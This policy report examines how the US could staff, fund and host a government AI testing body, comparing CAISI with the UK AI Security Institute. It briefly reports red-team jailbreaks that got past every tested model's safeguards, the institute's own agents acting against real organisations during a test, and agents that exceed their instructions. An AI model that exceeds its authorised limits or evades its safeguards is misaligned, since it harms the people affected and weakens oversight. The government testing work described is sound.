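Borrowing someone who already has a clearance is usually much quicker than clearing someone new. Within the Defense Department, approving the transfer of a cleared worker takes up to two days. Moving to the Energy Department can be harder. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* offers people with another agency's clearance a "rapid path", but only "under certain conditions". Under its *Personnel Security* order, the department "retains absolute authority" over its own personnel security.

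Part of the delay has been clerical. ClearanceJobs (2020) explained that the Defense and Energy departments kept their records in databases that couldn't exchange information, so Energy staff had to verify each person's status separately. The government is now merging vetting records into a single repository, which should help. But GAO also doubts the data on transfers, so it is hard to know how often one agency accepts another's decision.

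The Energy Department also can't solve the problem by recruiting only people who already have its clearance, because its regulations forbid it to make a clearance a condition of applying for a job.

### An engineer who starts the process on 1 December

Suppose an agency sends an engineer the forms for a Top Secret clearance on 1 December 2026, the same day a developer hands over a model for a 30-day review. In the table, the developer releases a new model every ten weeks, which is about the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

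| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The engineer gets the forms, and the review begins |
| 25 December | A preliminary decision lets the engineer start unclassified work |
| 30 December | The review ends |
| 9 February 2027 | The developer releases its next model |
| 14 February | The clearance would arrive if the agency met the 75-day target |
| 20 April | The developer releases another model |
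| 28 April | The clearance arrives, at the average for the fastest 90% |
| 1 August | The clearance arrives, at the average for defence contractors |

The engineer misses all the classified work in this review and probably in the next two. Even if an agency met its target, the engineer would miss that work on the first two models. The actual delay would be longer because these averages exclude recruiting time, and getting access to a compartment could add further time.

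An engineer who joins for two years and waits 148 days for a clearance spends a fifth of the appointment without access to secret questions. The engineer can still use some of that time, since there is plenty of unclassified software to write.

A testbed could instead sponsor a reserve of university researchers and other specialists, clear them in advance and call them in for a few weeks when a model arrives. They would have to practise on the testbed's systems beforehand, and each would need a real role to justify the clearance.

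### Pay and ways around the civil service

CAISI recruits under direct-hire authority, which lets NIST skip rating and ranking applicants for jobs that have a severe shortage of candidates. NIST also has its own pay system, with broad salary bands and performance-based raises. CAISI's notice covers the top two bands for such staff, which roughly match the three highest grades of the ordinary federal scale. Salaries on that scale stop at a little under $200,000 in 2026.

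In December 2025 OpenAI advertised $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on dangerous AI capabilities. Most of the company's engineers have lower salaries than this senior post offered. But shares can be worth more than the salary, and a federal agency has nothing similar to offer.

President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI needed more money to compete. He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The government has several ways to do this:

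| Route | What it offers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's direct hires | A quick appointment that NIST can extend to four years | Federal pay |
| "Critical technical experts" under H.R. 9363 | Up to 15 people on high executive salaries | The bill hasn't passed |
| Temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | University researchers for two years, or up to four, who keep their university jobs | Companies can't take part |
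| Staff of the national laboratories | Contractors outside civil service pay scales, many of whom already have a Q clearance | They have other work, and NIST may have to pay for their time |
| US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 | Technologists on two-year terms across government | Mostly early in their careers, and many agencies want them |

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on CAISI, ties the experts' pay to executive rates set by law. The highest rate on the federal Executive Schedule, which covers cabinet secretaries, is a little over $250,000. If benefits added a third, 15 people at that rate would cost about $5 million a year, a quarter of the money in the bill. The amendment that Obernolte withdrew would have replaced the cap on the number of experts with what the House Science Committee called a "sufficient number". Without more money, hiring more experts would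 leave less for computers and other staff.

Higher pay would help most in recruiting people who are undecided. Federal salaries are unlikely to match a leading company's offer, so a testbed has to attract engineers in other ways. It can offer access to models from several developers, secret tests that no company can run, and some influence over what officials do. That last attraction is weaker when the White House stops the office from publishing its work.

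### CAISI's staff, and those who left

CAISI has fewer than a third as many staff as UK AISI but some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its budget sets a rough limit on hiring. If each employee earned $197,000 and benefits added a third, $10 million would pay for 38 people and nothing else. It would pay for more if some were less senior, and staff whom other agencies lend and pay for don't count towards the limit, but CAISI also has to pay for computing.

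The office's staff faced dismissal in early 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and that CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would be "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported that as many as 500 of NIST's about 3,400 employees were at risk. The office was 15 months old, so many of its staff would still have been on probation. These reports describe a plan and don't establish how many of the institute's staff eventually left. Critics of the plan warned in Lawfare that the country would lose people who had helped build its lead in AI.

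The office's leadership has changed repeatedly in 2026. Chris Fall became director in April, after the Commerce Department dropped its first choice, and resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. By November the office still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press mentioned other departures without saying how many.

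Job security matters to someone who would give up company shares to join. According to CAISI's notice, new staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". An engineer who waits five months for a clearance could be out of work seven months later.

### Testers from the companies they test

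Most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and many own shares in it. A tester who evaluates a former employer's model may go easy on it to protect those shares or a friendship, or be too harsh because they left on bad terms. A tester who hopes to join a developer later also has a reason to go easy on its model.

Federal criminal law bars federal employees from working on a matter that directly affects their own or their spouse's finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. CAISI's staff must file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Since a new tester could complete a model review in those 30 days, a testbed should ask for the information before the tester starts work on a model.

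Selling shares in an AI company removes a tester's most obvious conflict of interest, but owners of shares in a private company can't always find a buyer or get permission to sell. A tester who keeps the shares can sit out tests of that company's models. But evaluators usually compare models, so a tester with Anthropic shares could still benefit from a bad score for OpenAI.

The rules also depend on how a person joins the testbed. The criminal law covers ordinary employees and university researchers on temporary assignment, but generally not the contractors who staff the national laboratories, so an agency that borrows laboratory staff has to put equivalent rules in its contract.

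Refusing to hire from developers would do more harm than good, even though it would avoid many of these conflicts. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. A team without people like him would probably be worse at getting a model to show its full ability, and could report that a dangerous model was harmless. That error would be harder to catch than biased grading, because a second person can regrade the same transcripts but won't find abilities in them that the team didn't know how to test.

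It makes sense to hire former employees of AI developers but limit what they decide. They could write software and design tests straight away, but would sell their shares before evaluating any developer and let others grade a former employer's models for a year or two. They could still explain how that company's models work, as long as they didn't reveal its trade secrets.

Politics can also keep recruits out, and an ethics agreement that deals with their shares can't protect them from a dispute between the president and a former employer. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department's first choice for director in April was Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

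### Can outside organisations do the classified work?

Some outside organisations already have the clearances needed for government AI testing. MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory do classified work for the government every day, and private contractors run nearly all of the laboratories whose weapons scientists would grade the nuclear tests. Representative Gottheimer defends government testing partly by saying that outside organisations lack the necessary clearances, which is true of many small evaluation groups that have had little reason to get them, but not of outside organisations in general.

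A small evaluator could also obtain clearances if an agency sponsored it. The company would need a facility clearance, for which officials check its security and any foreign ownership or influence. DCSA aims to finish 90% of these checks within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and to settle any measures against foreign influence within an average of 45 days, but Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. The evaluator's staff would face the same wait as other contractors, now about eight months, although some of that wait could overlap with the vetting of the company.

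An outside organisation could therefore be ready for classified testing in nine months to two years. That is too slow to test a model due next month, but not much slower than building a new government team, whose members also need clearances. Outside organisations can also pay more than the civil service, which makes recruiting easier.

Even with clearances, contractors still need an agency to share its secret test questions with them, and they have no authority over other agencies' computers or cyber ranges. They may also depend on developers for income, a conflict of interest that federal employees don't have. These are better reasons than clearances for keeping government staff in charge of the tests, even if contractors do much of the work.

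## How the UK AI Security Institute built its capacity

In June 2023 the British government employed almost nobody who could test a frontier model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI, had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to take the job. UK AISI, part of DSIT, now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million). Its history is the best available guide to how long it takes a government to build such a team and how much it costs.

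### A taskforce with £100 million

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in April 2023. It received an initial £100 million from the government. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised it the same "agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The chair, technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

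The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, was still subject to the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest policy as the rest of its department, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth's direct access to the prime minister probably helped more than any legal exemption. When the taskforce needed a director who understood government, Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had been running his domestic private office.

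Hogarth hired researchers from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, from non-profits and from universities. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the years his researchers had spent on frontier AI.

| Date | Technical team | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | – | More than 50 years |
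| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | – |
| November 2026 | More than 100 | – |

Total years of experience is a crude measure because a few senior people can raise it a lot. It tripled in the seven weeks before the end of October, then rose by only 12% in the next three months. Two well-known early recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, stepped back during that time.

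On 1 November 2023 the team demonstrated some of the risks of AI at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The next day Sunak made the taskforce permanent by launching it as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), its founding paper, committed the government to continuing the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

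Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by 5 February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. That was less than eight months after he started work, but he had £100 million and the prime minister's support. A new American testbed without those advantages would probably take longer, and its classified tests would also have to wait for security clearances.

### Offices, first results and a new name

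At first the institute could not test every model that developers released. It chose models partly by how much computing power was used to train them and how many people would be able to use them. It published its first results in May 2024, when it also announced an office in San Francisco to supplement its London headquarters. The institute said the second office would let it hire more people, work more closely with its American counterpart and get to know more researchers.

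On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but its stated remit narrowed. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects to evaluate. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on research into criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images.

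The government granted the institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. CAISI, with much less money, had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but an office can evaluate the same model several times, so the two totals are a poor measure of which office does more.

The institute's work on safeguards is easier to judge. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which work on almost any subject. Finding one used to take minutes, but with a later generation of models it took several hours, about 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute reports these weaknesses to the developers,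 who try to fix them, so its work may account for some of the improvement.

### Pay and recruitment

Hogarth said his hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute pays staff up to £145,000 a year, and that senior leaders can earn more. That is far more than most British civil servants earn, though many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

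In dollars the limit is about $195,000, almost the same as the most an ordinary American federal employee can earn. So the British institute grew faster than CAISI because it has money to pay more people, not because its salaries are higher. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum and benefits added a third, they would cost about £19 million a year, less than a third of the institute's budget. The rest can pay for other staff, computing, contractors and research grants. On similar assumptions, 38 people would use up CAISI's whole appropriation.

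The institute can also choose from a wider range of people than an American testbed can. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American, whereas an American testbed could rarely use a foreigner for classified tests. Britain also restricts who can do secret work, but much of the institute's testing uses material that isn't secret, and it can hire foreign researchers for that.

### Computers and access to models

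In its first months the taskforce borrowed computing from a data science team in Downing Street. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of AI chips. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, which serves researchers across the country. UK AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in that resource and a related supercomputer programme.

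Priority access is much cheaper than owning a supercomputer. But the AI Research Resource is for general research, so an American office that copied this arrangement would still need a secure enclave for secret questions and unreleased model weights.

The institute's access to closed models depends on companies' promises. In June 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to give the taskforce early access to their models. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. These promises have often led to valuable access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

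It is less clear how much the companies disclose about how they make their models. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about training, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches". Both could be true if developers describe their methods only in general terms.

### Intelligence agencies, defence scientists and contractors

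The taskforce brought in the intelligence agencies at the start. Its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, which intercepts communications for Britain much as the NSA does for the United States. Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser responsible for intelligence, and Paul Christiano, who now leads AI safety work at CAISI, were also members. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director.

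For cyber tests, the institute draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. In 2025 the government added a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, headquartered at Porton Down. Scientists there have worked on defences against chemical and biological weapons for more than a century, so they can judge dangerous answers that a software engineer can't. The institute's early connection with health bodies was weaker. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, sat on the advisory board, but her role was to advise on everyday uses of AI in medicine.

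When the government renamed the institute, it listed chemical and biological weapons among the risks to study but did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States is further ahead on nuclear testing, at least in public, because its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude for nuclear knowledge in a Top Secret cloud.

Outside organisations filled many of the other gaps. The taskforce had 11 partners by October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. The partners included Trail of Bits for cybersecurity, Gryphon Scientific for biology, and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour by models. Heidy Khlaaf led the work at Trail of Bits.

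Contractors let a small team start testing before it could hire every kind of specialist, but the best contractors are also in demand elsewhere. Apollo now has agreements with both the UK government and OpenAI, and Faculty, another of the 11, was Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator. If the institute wanted a firm to check a developer's work, the best-qualified one might already work for that developer.

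### How much Britain already had

Hogarth's reports describe a start-up, and the research team really was new. Much of what it relied on was not.

| Component | What the British state already had | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Hackers and analysts at GCHQ, weapons scientists at Porton Down | Researchers who had worked on frontier models |
| Computers | A data science team's machines in Downing Street | Priority on Isambard-AI and other national computers |
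| Access to models | Nothing formal | Voluntary promises from developers |
| Tests | Long experience of cyber defence and weapons science | Automated tests of AI models, and Inspect to run them |
| The body in charge | A ministry with lawyers, accounts and a Treasury budget | A small team with a direct line to the prime minister |

The United States has much larger versions of most things in the middle column, including national laboratories with both weapons scientists and classified computers. It already has some of the new things, since CAISI has skilled researchers and agreements with five developers. Britain's experience suggests that an American testbed could progress quickly with a modest number of new staff if the agencies that own the existing components agree to share them, a question the prime minister could settle himself in Britain.

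### When Anthropic withheld a model

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Ed Davey, an opposition leader, raised the report in Parliament with Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who answered in general terms about risks to national security. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week.

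That reply didn't deny the report or say whether the institute would get the model. It is unclear how the dispute ended, but the relationship continued. In October the government announced that a new biosecurity programme would receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits don't guarantee that testers will get the next model before its public release.

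Anthropic had given the institute access to Mythos five months earlier, when almost no other government could test it. The law had not changed since, so the institute could do little except complain, and it risked losing more access if it did so publicly.

Earlier delays are harder to trace. In May 2024 the institute refused to name the companies whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Outsiders therefore could not check which companies had kept their 2023 promises. The institute now names most of the models it writes about, so a missing model is easier to notice.

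### What changed in 2026

Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Later that month Jade Leung stepped down for personal reasons as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser. She became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had a permanent director again, Henry de Zoete, who had advised a prime minister on AI.

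The October Budget included another £120 million for the institute. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual funding by about 60%. The government also announced £165 million for the biosecurity programme, including £100 million for a new laboratory. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This work differs from testing whether a model helps novices make a virus, but the two could share scientists and equipment.

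A further £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). In July, the institute's own agents acted against real organisations during a test.

On 30 November the institute published a letter to Burnham, at his request. The institute's directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Sharing its expertise could help the institute set international standards, but running tests for other governments takes staff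 away from its work for the UK.

### Could the United States copy it?

Advocates of a stronger CAISI often point to the UK AI Security Institute as a model. Transformer warns that copying the institute may be neither feasible nor effective, partly because the two governments work so differently. How feasible or effective copying would be depends on the component.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
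| Political backing | Regular access to the prime minister | Little influence on major decisions |
| Money | £66 million a year, with a long-term commitment | About $15 million this year, some of it a loan |
| Hiring | Up to £145,000 for most staff; foreigners can join | Similar pay; classified work almost always needs a US citizen |
| Distance from developers | Part of a ministry that promotes AI; needs their goodwill | Part of a ministry that promotes business; needs their goodwill |
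| Publication | Publishes often, but keeps some findings secret | Under White House orders to stop since June |

The biggest difference between the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, is political backing. From August 2025 until September 2026, Leung split her time between the institute and Downing Street and reported directly to the prime minister. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the Commerce Department blocked it with export controls, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect on it.

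A president could give CAISI's director the same access without asking Congress, and could take it away just as easily. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started as director.

The UK institute's funding is harder to copy. A British prime minister normally has a majority in Parliament and can put extra funding in the Budget, but in the United States Congress has to appropriate it. CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that it is spending over two years. The loan comes from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer also reports that a House procedural rule stopped members from authorising more than $20 million in H.R. 9363, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Matching the British budget would take more than four times that ceiling.

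Both offices have trouble keeping their distance from developers. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, so he missed a large rise in its value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion. The government still has its own interest in developers. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

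The institute depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to soften its findings about their products, but the evidence that it has done so is weak. It has reported serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested, and its account of GPT-6 Astra's supply chain attacks was much less flattering than OpenAI's.

Developers' safety reports give some idea of what the extra money buys. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out or that officials classified. It has the ability, since it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

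The two governments have moved in opposite directions on publication. Burnham asked the British institute to publish a warning five months after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. The British institute has never published everything. It keeps many of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it shares some findings only with companies and other parts of government.

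UK AISI is not legally independent. It is a directorate of DSIT, so a future prime minister who disliked its findings could silence it or cut its budget. It has kept its backing under three prime ministers and a change of governing party, a good but short record. Congress could give CAISI firmer legal protection than UK AISI has, though that would not guarantee the president's support.

### What the institute still can't do

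By design, the institute can't make anyone hand over a model, act on its findings or delay a release. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions about release. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the party for not having brought a bill to Parliament by December 2025. Antony Declercq, then the institute's head of institutional strategy, had nevertheless led work on how to design a regulator, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. In November 2026 Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent.

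A law requiring tests would be of limited help, because Britain has no independent developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Parliament could require a test before anyone sells a frontier model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. The requirement would be much less effective for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners.

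The American government can also restrict a British tester's access to models. It imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which such a tester might need, and it could use the same power on a model whose developer was willing to share it. CAISI doesn't face that problem because the companies it tests are mostly American and its own department imposes the controls.

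## Which institution runs the testbed

In the United States, the secrets, machines and specialists that a testbed needs belong to several departments, and nobody below the president can order all of them to cooperate. A testbed therefore also includes the institution that runs it, which needs the authority to receive models from developers, call on staff in other agencies, pay for their time, and decide who sees the results. In December 2026, no American agency had all of these powers.

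### How agencies work together now

CAISI borrows people from other agencies mainly through TRAINS, the task force it chairs. The task force's founding members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health, CISA and the Defense Department's data and AI office. According to NIST, members develop tests and assess risks together. They look at weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, but NIST does not name the new ones.

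The chair of a task force can ask for help but can't order it. Suppose CAISI wants five weapons scientists from Lawrence Livermore for a 30-day test, and NNSA needs them for a weapons programme that is running late. No public rule obliges NNSA to release them. CAISI could ask the Secretary of Commerce to call the Secretary of Energy, and could then appeal to the White House, but much of the 30 days might pass before anyone decided.

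Agencies can settle such questions in advance with a memorandum of understanding, which typically lists what each side provides and who resolves disputes. It usually transfers no money, and either side can normally withdraw. NIST signed one with the Energy Department's Office of Science in August 2026 as part of the Genesis Mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST will do its share of the work through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). This memorandum is mostly about using AI, and the Office of Science doesn't oversee the weapons laboratories, which belong to NNSA. A testbed would need a separate agreement that covers those laboratories, as the TEST AI Act would have required.

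One agency pays another to do a job through an arrangement called reimbursable work. Under the Economy Act of 1932, the general law on this, the agency placing the order must have money available, decide that the order is in the government's interest, and find that no private company could do the work as conveniently or cheaply. It then pays the actual cost. The Energy Department's laboratories do a lot of work for other agencies this way and normally charge for overhead as well as salaries.

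These charges could take up most of CAISI's budget, which is roughly $15 million this year. If a laboratory charges $450,000 for a year of a specialist's time, keeping five weapons scientists on call all year would cost $2.25 million, or 15% of the budget. Adding ten biologists and ten hackers at the same rate would bring the total to $11.25 million, or three-quarters of the budget.

An agency can sometimes lend staff for free. Federal auditors have generally accepted this only if the work also serves the lender's mission or the loan is too small to matter, since the lender would otherwise be spending money on something Congress didn't fund. The NSA can easily argue that testing how well AI can hack serves its mission. Congress's annual spending laws have long barred agencies from pooling money for an interagency committee unless a statute allows it, so TRAINS probably couldn't collect dues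 from its members. NIST didn't say who pays when it announced the task force.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI has no statute of its own, and the White House overruled it or its parent department several times in 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Collin Burns removed in April after four days as director because it realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. That resignation may mean less, because *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official indicated the appointment had been temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI.

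Soon after CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, it was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its executive order, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order gave the NSA the deciding role and doesn't mention CAISI.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies, so the order mainly limited what the public learned.

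Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

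CAISI's July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were the kind of work Budd had defended, though nothing public shows that his letter led to them. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports on certain AI systems had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI can still issue advice, as it did in October with guidance on agents that exceed their instructions.

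These events are good evidence that an office inside NIST can't resist the White House, but weaker evidence that NIST is the wrong host. The president also directs the Energy Department and the NSA and could give either the same instructions.

### Four possible hosts

The table compares the powers that each candidate had in late 2026.

| Power | NIST | Energy laboratories | NSA | Research centres |
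|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive models | Agreements with five developers | Separate arrangements, such as those for Claude and o3 | Voluntary framework for cyber testing | Only if a developer or sponsor arranges it |
| Call on other agencies' staff | By request, through TRAINS | By request | By request | Through their sponsor |
| Pay for their time | About $15 million for everything | Large budgets, mostly for other programmes | Classified budget | Depends on the sponsor |
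| Decide who sees results | In principle, but the White House has intervened | The department, within the law on nuclear secrets | With the Treasury and CISA | Mainly the sponsor |

**NIST** has the best relationship with developers. It doesn't regulate them, collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law, so a company risks less by giving it a model with the safeguards off. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company's support for the office that tests its models deserves some suspicion, but a voluntary testbed depends on developers being willing to submit models.

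The main objection to NIST is that it is small and has no weapons secrets. More money would help it grow. NIST could also get security clearances for more of its staff, but NNSA would still control the nuclear questions and the NSA would still control its own hacking techniques. Some also worry that NIST's parent department exists to promote business. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State department for this reason.

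H.R. 9363 would order a study of whether to move CAISI from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. The House discussion draft would have gone further by requiring CAISI to license the private organisations that audit developers. Licensing auditors would give CAISI more influence, but it would weaken the best argument for hosting the testbed there, because developers would be showing their most dangerous models to an office with power over their auditors.

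**The Energy Department's laboratories** have nearly everything else a testbed needs. The department employs the nuclear weapons scientists, many biologists and the operators of several cyber ranges, and it owns classified computers that have already run a frontier model. If it hosted the nuclear evaluations, the questions and answer keys would never have to leave its systems.

But those people and machines have other work, and the department is a partner of the companies it would test. It installed OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, built a classifier with Anthropic, and promotes AI in science through the Genesis Mission. A laboratory manager who has just persuaded colleagues to rely on a model won't welcome a report that it is dangerous. The partnerships also help laboratory staff get to know the models well. Moving the testbed to NIST would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it,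 because NIST has also joined the Genesis Mission. If the department hosted the testbed, the testers should have their own budget and report to someone who isn't responsible for getting scientists to use AI.

**The NSA** is the strongest candidate to run cyber tests. Its staff know how skilled intruders work and which defences government networks depend on, and the June order already gives it the deciding vote. It is less suited to biology and nuclear weapons tests, for which it would have to borrow experts, as NIST does.

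The main objection to the NSA running the testbed is that it is an intelligence agency that wants frontier models for itself. Its deputy director spoke in August about wanting access to them, which might mean using a company's service, running a model on government systems, or using one to test the security of classified networks, according to Defense One (2026). Any of these would make the agency a user of the models. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes that office's mission as promoting the secure "development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems. The Congressional Research Service explains that NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump issued in June, tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

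An assessor that is also a customer might go easy on a model it wants to buy, or call a model too dangerous for general release because it wants to keep the advantage. The conflict is sharpest when a model finds an unknown flaw in popular software during a test. A defender would tell the software's maker, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. The government has an interagency process for such decisions, but the model's developer has no say in it. A company with many customers abroad may also not want them to know that a foreign intelligence service examined its next model before they saw it.

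Secrecy makes these conflicts hard to check. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a source who says only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the unpublished framework. If that is right, smaller developers know less about the rules than their largest competitors.

**Federally funded research centres** are private organisations, usually non-profits or parts of universities, that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The October proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have them assess the NSA's standards. The strongest argument for them is that they have no stake in the outcome, since their sponsors restrict outside work.

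The proposal's author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, concedes that another layer takes time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. That may be too optimistic, since staff with clearances and AI skills are probably busy already, and Congress usually caps how much technical work the department can buy from its centres in a year.

The main objection is that the centres are too close to the agencies they would check. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, for example, is helping to build the platform for Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to CPO Magazine. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle is separate from the NSA's benchmark, but the institute would still judge the work of agencies it also serves.

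This design is partly compatible with the others. All but one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories are also legally federally funded research centres, and a centre could check test questions and scoring for any host. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The tests would stay secret, but companies could see why officials chose one partner over another.

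### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Neither of the White House's autumn announcements changed who tests models. The accord six companies signed on 29 September did not give any government laboratory access to anything, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' promises.

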